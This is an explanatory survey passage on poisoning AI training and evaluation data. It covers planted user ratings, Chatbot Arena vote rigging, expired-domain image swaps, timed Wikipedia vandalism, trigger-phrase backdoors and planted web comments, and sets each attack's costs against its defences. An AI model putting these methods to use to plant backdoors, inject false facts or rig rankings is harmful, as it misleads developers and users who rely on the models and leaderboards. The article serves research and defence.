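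They then gave the model questions with two possible answers, one true or safe and one planted. It chose the planted statement about the invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question to his requests. The rate rose from 34% to 80.7% for the false news and reached 53% for the insecure code. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

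For comparison, Hillel and colleagues also put false replies about the animals directly into the training data. The model then chose the planted answer 97% of the time, so the restrictions on an ordinary user reduced the attack's effect by about a third. When there are only two options, a rate near 50% shows that the model no longer prefers the true answer, but not that it believes the false one.

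Most people ask chatbots open questions, and the results for facts and news were much weaker on those. After training on up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them from the attacker, the model still gave its usual answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, 16% of its answers contained planted content. When Hillel and colleagues put the false replies about animals straight into the data, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers, so preference tuning can teach a model new facts. The difficulty seems to be getting what the model learns from an artificial request to carry over to normal questions.

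The insecure code is the exception, because the model wrote it in 60% of its answers to open programming requests after only the standard 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something new. Zephyr-7B had presumably seen many programs that skip the identity check, because programmers often do so during testing. The attack is therefore most worrying for coding assistants, whose users might copy the insecure line without noticing it.

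Hillel and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with DPO to see whether the weakness was specific to KTO. With DPO, the planted answer appeared in 11% of two-option questions, compared with 51% to 65% with KTO, and in 5% of open questions. These figures don't fit well with their description of the effects as "comparable to KTO". Their wording doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the rate itself or the increase over the original model. The experiment suggests that a developer can't avoid the problem entirely by choosing DPO, although the attack was far weaker on the main test.

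### How close the experiments come to a real product

In the news experiments, the effect became statistically significant with 100 false ratings. It remained large when 10,000 ordinary ratings diluted them, with the model choosing the false news in 73% of two-option questions. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false ratings matters more than their share. They suggest that ordinary ratings do little to cancel the false ones because they concern other subjects, while the false ones all push the model in the same direction. Fu and colleagues' exponential relationship can't show whether number or share matters more, because the two rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

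The 100 poisoned ratings made up about 1% of the 10,100 in the data. A provider that trains on a million ratings would dilute the same 100 to 0.01%, and nobody has shown that the attack would still work at that level. If its success depends on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share, a single patient user could affect a large product. The result also comes from two-option questions about false news, where the unpoisoned model already chose the false answer a third of the time.

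The feedback was also simulated in that Hillel and colleagues used a script to assemble the ratings from prepared true and false statements, rather than recording a user's conversations with a live service. Their appendix lists one file of invented facts for both training and evaluation, so some of the two-option scores may reflect recognition of sentences the model had already seen. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and went through a single round of tuning.

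A real provider could remove much of this poisoned feedback before training. A hundred requests from one account for a random choice between two sentences would be easy to spot, and the provider could discard ratings wherever the user had dictated the possible replies. An attacker would respond by varying the wording and spreading the requests over several accounts. Hillel and colleagues did not test these defences or ways to evade them. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine, and they informed the major providers of the attack.

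### Scores on a public leaderboard

User votes also determine public rankings of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A high rank brings publicity and can influence funding and sales, so developers have a motive to cheat.

The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula with one score for each model instead of one for each reply. It fits all the scores together, choosing those that make the recorded votes most probable. A model's rank therefore also depends on votes between other models.

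Suppose that A and B have never met, but each has met C a hundred times. A won 60 times and B won 62. The formula puts A ahead of C by log(60 ÷ 40), or 0.41, and B ahead of C by log(62 ÷ 38), or 0.49, so B ranks first. Ten dishonest voters then choose C over B. B now has 62 wins and 48 losses, so its lead over C shrinks to log(62 ÷ 48), or 0.26, and it falls behind A. The table shows the scores, set so that they add up to zero.

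| Model | Score before | Score after ten votes for C over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| C | −0.30 | −0.22 |

A now ranks first, although none of the ten new votes involved it. The first four would have been enough. A real leaderboard would also have compared A and B with each other and with many other models, so a single vote would move the scores much less.

### Rigging with new votes

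The obvious way to cheat is to wait for one's own model to appear and vote for it. With more than 190 models on the site, each appears in only about 1% of contests. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that gaining a single place this way takes over 10,000 interactions. The paper proposes using every contest, with the attacker working out each time whether a win for either side, a tie or no vote would most help his model catch up with the one ranked just above it.

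Researchers tested vote rigging by adding simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones, which covered 129 models. A few hundred rigged votes could be enough to raise a model's rank. With 20,000, just over 1% of the total, the target models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in matchups that included the target model. One target model rose by five or six places even when the simulation never let it compete. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

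In those tests the attacker knew which models he was judging, but visitors to the real site see the names only after voting. Min and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise 25 models by their writing, and it identified the right one about 79% of the time. They also tested it on 360 replies from three models obtained through Chatbot Arena, and it was right on at least 22 of every 30. In a smaller simulation with about 23,000 votes, attackers who used the classifier raised their models by an average of five places with the full voting record and three with only the public scores.

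### Added models and chosen prompts

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took a public set of over 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models and let an attacker add up to 10,000 more. Calculating the best vote in every contest raised models by up to 20 places. Models rose by up to 15 places under a much simpler rule, in which the attacker votes for his own model if he recognises it and otherwise for the reply he thinks is worse. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total.

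Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack that requires only permission to enter more models, without any false votes. They trace it to the Borda count, an election method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Rankings based on the Bradley–Terry formula share many of the Borda count's weaknesses.

For example, suppose three of five voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. B wins by three points to two. Someone now enters C, which the first three voters rank last and the other two rank between A and B. B gets two points from each of the first three voters and none from the others, totaling 6. A gets one point from each of the first three and two from each of the others, totaling 7. A now wins, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

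In the leaderboard data, adding up to ten copies of a well-chosen model raised other models by up to 15 places, though gains of one to seven places were more typical. Anyone who can submit models could try this, but an operator should easily notice ten near-identical entries.

A third method exploits voters' freedom to choose their prompts. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can write all their prompts in Hungarian and vote honestly. In the simulation, this lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th. Choosing prompts by type, such as mathematics or creative writing, worked almost as well as choosing them by language and would be harder to spot. A check for false votes would not detect either approach, because each vote reflects a real preference and only the mix of prompts is misleading.

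Adding models and choosing prompts together moved one model up 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places from the combination. A small change in score can also cause a large jump in rank. Fleisig and colleagues found that the easiest models to move by voting were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, where a few points can carry a model past many others.

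Both studies simulated attacks using past votes and did not try to change the live rankings. Fleisig and colleagues estimate that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of it would be over 100,000 votes, which is far harder to produce unnoticed than 2,000. Its rankings for code and search are closer in size to the data in the study. Min and colleagues sometimes needed only a few hundred votes on a much larger record, probably because the models' scores were close together and the votes were chosen more carefully.

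### What the operators do and what researchers propose

According to Min and colleagues, Chatbot Arena already guards against manipulation by looking for bots and unusual voting patterns, removing duplicate prompts, and discarding votes where a reply has revealed the model's name. Limits on daily votes from one internet address could stop an attacker who needs tens of thousands of votes. Min and colleagues told the operators about their attack in September 2024.

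Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, two of the researchers behind Chatbot Arena, also co-wrote a 2025 study of vote manipulation that proposed a statistical test for dishonest voters. LMArena has been less ready to accept another criticism, that private testing before release and uneven sampling favour some companies, and published a reply. Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of this problem as debated.

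Min and colleagues tried out three defences:

- The site can suspend a user who gives the same answer many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever his model was absent, but one who votes at random in those contests escapes it.
- The statistical test compares a user's votes with those of normal voters. It caught the more powerful version of the attack at first. When the attacker cast about a fifth of his votes normally, its accuracy fell to 20%, while he lost less than 15% of his gain.
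- The site can discard any vote for a model that its past record makes unlikely to win. With the strictest setting, attackers still gained six or seven places instead of about ten.

If the site discards every loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, it also discards honest votes that record real upsets, which makes errors in the ranking harder to correct.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering added models by limiting the number of similar entries and giving more weight to wins by strong models. The new weights cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The researchers also suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model and stopping people from viewing many contests without voting. Verified accounts would make it harder for one person to vote many times.

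A site could counter attackers who choose their prompts by sorting all prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that a flood of Hungarian prompts could not dominate the result. But equal weights might make small groups a target. If a language with 50 votes counts as much as one with 50,000, an attacker needs very few votes to control the smaller language's result. A minimum size for each group, or a limit on its weight, would reduce that risk.

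### When rigged votes become training data

A leaderboard vote contains a prompt, two replies and a choice, which is what a reward model learns from. LMArena has released the votes that Fleisig and colleagues used, and the licence lets others reuse them with credit. Developers have used public votes in a similar way before. Stanford Human Preferences, one of the datasets in the Best-of-Venom experiments, turns Reddit upvotes and downvotes into 349,000 preference pairs for training.

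Votes cast to change a ranking would probably be a poor way to plant a particular claim. An attacker who votes for the worse reply whenever his own model is absent produces wrong labels on every subject, which would mostly make the reward model slightly less accurate. His votes for his own model have a more consistent effect, because they reward whatever distinguishes its replies, such as length or layout. A chatbot trained on them might pick up that style. Neither leaderboard study trained a model on rigged votes, so the size of either effect is unknown.

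Users' prompts can bias evaluations separately from their votes. Fleisig and colleagues point out that developers may reuse a leaderboard's prompts to test new models in private. If supporters of one model have filled the collection with prompts that suit it, those tests will also favour similar models.

A leaderboard operator who discovers rigged votes can delete them and recalculate the ranking, but anyone who has already downloaded the dataset still has the rigged votes and may keep training on them.

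## Image links and Wikipedia snapshots

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, copyright and privacy discourage publishers from distributing copies of the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists more than five billion pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Every user has to download the pictures from the original sites. Unlike the votes in a published file, a picture can therefore change between the day the dataset's curator collected it and the day somebody trains on it.

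Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get poison into the big public datasets. Their paper became the founding result on the subject because they found two cheap ways to do it. An attacker can replace the pictures behind old links or make short-lived false edits to Wikipedia.

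### Expired domains

Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, the name expires and anyone can register it. The new owner controls what every old address on the site returns, including any image links listed in a dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later user see different content at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, but can't change the captions, because they are part of the published list.

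To find out how much of the data was exposed, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then calculated how many pictures someone with $1,000 could control by buying the domains with the most pictures per dollar. The table gives their results for six of the datasets.

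| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

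Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. When the researchers measured COYO-700M on the day of its release, they could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the first sites had disappeared by the end. Controlling 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M would have cost at most $60 a year at 2023 prices.

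Controlling an old link is useful only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived, about 15 million a month. Many came from ordinary web crawlers, so the researchers counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests to the domains were for those pictures. Most of these visitors also went through the links in the same arbitrary order as the dataset's list, which is further evidence that they were downloading the dataset, because there is no reason for a general crawler to follow that order.

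By this count, an attacker could have poisoned over 800 downloads. Carlini and colleagues give the period as six months in one place, although their server ran for twelve. The domains returned only an error message, so nobody received false pictures. The count doesn't measure how many of the downloads were later used to train a model, or how many of those models anyone used.

### What a thousand pictures can do

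The researchers tested split-view poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained a CLIP model, which turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers and learns to give a picture and its caption similar lists. To classify a new picture, the model compares the picture's numbers with those of several labels, such as "apple", and picks the closest label.

For each of ten labels, the researchers chose one unrelated picture and used it to replace 1,000 images whose captions contained the label. Training then paired the same picture with 1,000 genuine captions about apples, for example, so the model could learn to connect the two. The model gave the intended label to six of the ten pictures, so the often-quoted success rate of 60% comes from ten pictures and a single trained model.

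A thousand pictures are only about 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The share that an attacker could control for $60 is much larger:

0.01% × 408,000,000 = 40,800 pictures

40,800 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 41

For $60 a year, an attacker could control about 41 times as many pictures as the test used for one label. But $60 might not be enough to attack 41 labels, because the attacker also needs pictures whose captions contain the right words. In the test, the domains for all ten labels could cost up to $1,000 in total. That sum would buy control of at least 0.05% of the dataset, or 204,000 pictures, while the ten labels required 10,000. Common words should appear in more than enough captions, but a rare name might not.

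A second test used the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter relies on a CLIP model to recognise sexual content. Nine of ten harmless pictures triggered the filter, again with 1,000 replacements for each target. Someone could use this to block a rival's advertisement or a politician's portrait.

Both tests used exact copies of one picture, which a developer could remove by searching the download for duplicates. Carlini and colleagues don't report a test that involved removing duplicates first. Slightly different versions of the picture would probably get past a search for exact copies, as the malware variants on VirusTotal would have. The attack is also targeted, so it is of little use to someone who wants to ruin the whole model.

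### The search for real attacks

Expired domains had been available to attackers for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used them. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release, according to public registration records, and now returned different pictures. They compared old and new pictures in two ways. The first used cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash, so this method finds virtually every altered picture, including one that a site has merely compressed again. The second compared what the pictures look like, which ignores such harmless changes, but an attacker might fool it.

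The researchers had the original files for CC3M and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of its pictures. They found one suspicious domain when they compared the pictures by appearance. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every picture requested. Comparing hashes led them to two more domains, but these still had the same owners, who had let the registrations lapse for a time and had re-encoded the pictures.

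The researchers no longer had the original LAION-400M image files, only the numerical embeddings that a CLIP model had computed from them. By August 2022, 183 million of the 408 million images had changed by a strict measure, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

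This is fairly good evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack of this kind on CC3M. The evidence is much weaker for LAION-400M, because the sample covered less than a thousandth of the domains with altered pictures, and an attack needs only about a thousand pictures. The search did not cover the other eight datasets, and it ended before publication made the method widely known. The advertisement also shows that a dataset can contain bad data without an attacker. A model trained on that download would be trained on the same advertisement paired with many unrelated captions.

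People have since begun to poison training data openly in another way. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines public tools that generate poisoned text and code, one of which its developers run as a web service. These tools don't depend on expired domains, so they don't change the result of the 2022 search, but they weaken the argument that nobody would bother to poison training data.

### Content hashes

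The curator can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of every picture along with its link. The downloading program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash differs from the published one. A new owner of the domain can still send a different picture, but can't make its hash match.

Harmless changes to a picture can also make it fail a hash check. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the hashes from 2018. A user who kept only the matching pictures would have had a third of the original dataset and lost 1.8 million available pictures, most of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, designed to stay the same when a picture is resized or compressed, would keep more of them. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, but attackers can craft a picture to match a given perceptual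 hash.

Hashes also give no protection unless someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but their publishers supplied no official download program. Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset could check the hashes. For the larger datasets, they added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

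Reviewers for a 2024 security conference were unimpressed by Carlini and colleagues' attack because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Both points are right, but the reply matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust a dataset. Even after the first version of the paper appeared, three more datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were released in 2023 without hashes.

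Six of the datasets in the study added hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION, the German non-profit behind the last four, made the hashes for LAION-400M optional. According to Carlini and colleagues, it did so because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

The hashes later helped LAION remove links to child sexual abuse material, a use nobody had planned. In December 2023 a researcher at Stanford found such links in LAION-5B, and LAION withdrew the dataset. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes how LAION compared the hashes it had computed because of the poisoning study with over 16 million hashes and links from child-protection organisations. LAION removed 2,236 links without having to open any of them. The revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, keeps a hash for each picture next to its address, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

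LAION describes these as MD5 hashes, but Carlini and colleagues report that LAION used SHA-256, the newer method they had recommended. People can create two files with the same MD5 hash, which is a known weakness. However, the buyer of an expired domain would have to match a file that someone else made, which is harder and still impractical with MD5. The date of the hashes is a bigger limitation. LAION computed them in early 2023, but it had collected the links in 2022 or before. If an attacker had replaced a picture in between, the hash would match the replacement instead of the original.

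Link lists are still in use, and it is unclear how many datasets from 2025 and 2026 include hashes. LAION's project catalogue, *Open by default*, lists LAION-BVD, a collection of 1.3 billion links to videos, but the entry doesn't mention hashes. The links lead to video platforms, which are unlikely to let their domains expire, so the original attack is less of a threat. Hashes would also be less practical if a platform stores several versions of each video and re-encodes them from time to time.

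### False edits that outlive their correction

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site in bulk. Instead, it publishes snapshots, each a copy of the whole encyclopedia as it stood when it was copied. Developers who train models on Wikipedia normally use one of these snapshots.

Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but their corrections don't change snapshots that already exist. Suppose someone changes a date in an article, the snapshot software copies the article five minutes later, and an editor restores the right date ten minutes after that. Readers see the false date for only fifteen minutes, but it remains in the snapshot for everyone who trains on it, perhaps years later.

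An attacker who edits Wikipedia at random moments will rarely get a malicious edit into a snapshot before it is reverted. But when Carlini and colleagues did their study, Wikipedia made its snapshots on a regular schedule and copied the articles in a predictable order, so an outsider could estimate when a given article would be copied. The researchers use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this predictability.

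To see how long false edits last without making any, the researchers searched 18 months of English Wikipedia's edit history for edits whose comments contained words such as "revert". About 32% of these corrections came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From these delays and the likely errors in an attacker's timing, the researchers estimated that an attacker who tried once on every article would get false text into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of them.

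The estimate is cautious in some ways, since it allows only one attempt per article, assumes that the attacker's timing is poor, and leaves out errors that no editor notices, which can get into a snapshot without any timing. But it also ignores blocked accounts and limits on the number of edits, and the researchers chose the best timing in hindsight, which can make it too high.

Many attacks would need far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia. An attacker who wanted 250 altered articles in one snapshot, enough for the backdoor that Graf and colleagues mention, would still need to make roughly 3,800 edits at that success rate, and Wikipedia's editors would very likely notice that many. Changing one fact in one article would be much easier to hide. A model might not learn the false fact, though, because other pages may state the true one. Carlini and colleagues did not train a model on an altered snapshot,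 so their work does not show whether it would.

Models also differ in how much they rely on Wikipedia. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of a later collection called the Pile, and a still smaller share of the documents in Dolma 3. Non-English datasets tend to rely on it more. Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English. The exposed share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can predict more accurately when an article will be copied.

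### Random order and delay

Copying the articles in random order would make the moment unpredictable. On English Wikipedia, editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, the chance that it reaches an article while the false text is there is

2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 10%

Carlini and colleagues conclude that random order would protect nearly 90% of articles. The remaining 10% is more than the 6.5% they give for the existing order because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a lower bound for an attacker with poor timing, and someone who knew the exact moment of the snapshot would succeed almost every time. Random order would help against such an attacker, but the figures don't show how much it would reduce the real risk. It would help less if the attacker used several accounts to restore the false text after each correction.

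A delay seems more effective. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day, and apply trusted editors' corrections from that day before releasing the snapshot. In the edit history, editors made about 50% of corrections within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would keep out about 90% of the false edits that editors eventually undo. Only trusted editors' changes should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true statements.

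The delay makes the content a day older, which hardly matters in a monthly snapshot, and it requires somebody to decide which editors to trust. It works less well for articles that few people watch and for languages with few active editors, and it doesn't stop lies that editors believe.

Carlini and colleagues told the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, about the problem before publishing, and researchers there acknowledged it. There is no public sign that the foundation has adopted either fix for its free snapshots. It did change the snapshot system in January 2026 (Wikimedia Foundation, *Publish Dumps 2*, 2026). Staff released a new type of export, ended the extra mid-month snapshot and marked the old full-content files as deprecated, but kept the old system's file of current articles, which several volunteers' programs depend on.

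Attackers can now target only one snapshot a month instead of two, but this appears to be a side effect of the new export system. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* states that the purpose is to guarantee a level of service and switch off the old export. The new system also checks whether its record of revisions is correct and complete, according to a Wikimedia Foundation planning document. This check would find a missing revision but not a false edit, because a false edit is recorded like any other revision.

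Wikimedia's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, lets customers choose whether to use a new version of an article at once or wait for the next. Since May 2024, according to its change log, the data for each version can include a "revert risk" score, a model's estimate of how likely editors are to undo the edit. An example edit in the service's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* has an estimated 74% chance of being undone. Waiting when the score is high should work well against crude vandalism, but an edit that adds a plausible false date may get a low score.

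Some of Wikimedia's snapshots come with a hash of the whole file, so users can check that they have an exact copy. The hash doesn't protect against false edits, because an exact copy includes any false text that was in an article when the software copied it.

General web crawls such as Common Crawl are harder to protect than either image links or Wikipedia because they have no trusted earlier version for comparison and no editors who review changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if many websites carry the same pair. An attacker would then have to plant the pair on many sites, much as he has to open many accounts to win a majority vote among labellers. The rule would also discard most of what is unusual on the web, including true information that only one site has published.

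## Comments and articles planted for web crawlers

Common Crawl saves many pages where any visitor can leave a comment, and language models may later train on those comments. To poison a model this way, an outsider has to get enough planted text past the developer's filters, so the danger depends on how much text the attack requires.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, assumed 0.1%. Even a small share is a lot of text for a large model, because developers train larger models on more data. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680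 tokens each.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to backdoor. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

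The researchers detected gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely ones. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 the attack failed.

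The table shows how little of the data 250 documents make up, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and documents of average length.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

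A larger model trains on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that these two effects roughly cancel out. The trigger probably also makes the poison more effective, because if it appears nowhere else, the clean text never teaches the model a different response to it.

Other experiments showed the same pattern. Doubling or halving the clean text for the two smaller models made little difference. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, which varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned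 examples needed. Hillel and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in user ratings, and Furukawa and Oprea had seen one in the records that made models leak.

### What 250 documents have not been shown to do

In its summary, Anthropic describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools in one particular situation, which may need more examples. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards.

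It is also unclear whether the backdoor would still work in a finished chatbot. In the language-switching test, more training on clean text slowly weakened it, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not give the models the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues did, and their gibberish backdoor survived. However, their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and they trained the large ones on less text than is usual for their size.

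Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset offers more places to plant text while the attacker still needs to plant only about the same amount. That holds only if the planted text reaches the dataset, which their experiments did not test because they put the documents there themselves.

### From a comment box to a training set

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a planted comment gets that far. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

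P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first figure, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection and found comment software on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of those pages, so no live site received any. Each poisoned comment was a question with an answer, and the comments averaged about 38 words. Software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

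Most of the losses came from filtering. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the test for English passed 40.4% of what remained, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest. Together, these rates give the 5.5%. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters work on whole documents, so whether a short comment on a good page gets through depends mostly on the page.

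Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it to reach 0.13%, which nobody could do unnoticed. The number of attempts needed for 250 surviving documents is more informative:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts. Most would fail immediately, because 96.6% of pages have no comment software. The attacker would post on about 6,500 pages, which ordinary comment spammers could easily do.

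Real attacks would probably need more. The 3.4% figure is based on pages that show comments, but some of those sites require an account, block automated posts or delete spam, so Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the opportunity for attackers. They also sampled pages that Common Crawl had already saved, whereas an attacker can't be sure that the crawler will return or that the comment will still be there when it does.

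The figure of 250 also comes from documents unlike web comments. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, hundreds of them gibberish, whereas a 38-word comment is perhaps 50 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed the gibberish attack, which has the best evidence of working with few poisoned documents. But about two-thirds of planted opinions, such as a claim that one brand is better than another, kept their meaning after rewriting.

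HALFLIFE suggests that advertisements don't work for planting text in crawled data, even though anyone can buy them and software places them automatically on thousands of pages. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch the advertisement, so the saved copy contains an empty box. Some other crawlers do run the scripts, but Graf and colleagues found that the main content of the advertisement still didn't appear in the extracted text.

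### What planted comments do to a model

To measure the effect on a model, Graf and colleagues wrote short exchanges that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed 40 exchanges about one pair, repeated as needed, into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then asked each model 20 new questions about the pair and compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the planted name with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would give the answer favouring the planted name the higher probability about half the time.

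They repeated the test after instruction tuning the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate was for poisoned models than for clean models of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.1% poison | Tuned, 0.001% poison | Tuned, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
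| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At 0.001% poison, the effect on pretrained models grows with model size. This may be because larger models saw more poison, not because they are more susceptible to it. The researchers trained every model on 40 tokens of text per parameter, so at the same share the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The 709-million-parameter model saw about 284,000 poisoned tokens at 0.001% and moved by 11.1 points. The smallest model saw about 260,000 at 0.01% and moved by 9.5 points. Here too, the amount of poison predicts the effect better than its share of the training text does.

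The amounts of poisoned text are far larger than 250 comments. For the largest model, 0.001% of the training data is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. If about 4% of posted comments survive extraction and filtering, an attacker would have to post roughly 250,000 to get 10,000 into the data. Those 10,000 would shift the pretrained model's preference by 11 points and the tuned model's by about two.

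Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The figures in the table come from comments formatted as a labelled chat between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Comments without labels moved the largest pretrained model almost as much, by 18.2 points, but after tuning the shift was −0.3 points. With only 20 questions for each pair, differences of two or three points could be chance.

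If the trend continued, ordinary tuning would remove nearly all of this kind of bias from a commercial model, though a model with 1.3 billion parameters is too small to support that conclusion with confidence. It's also unclear whether tuning would remove a backdoor, because the clean examples used for tuning would not contain its trigger.

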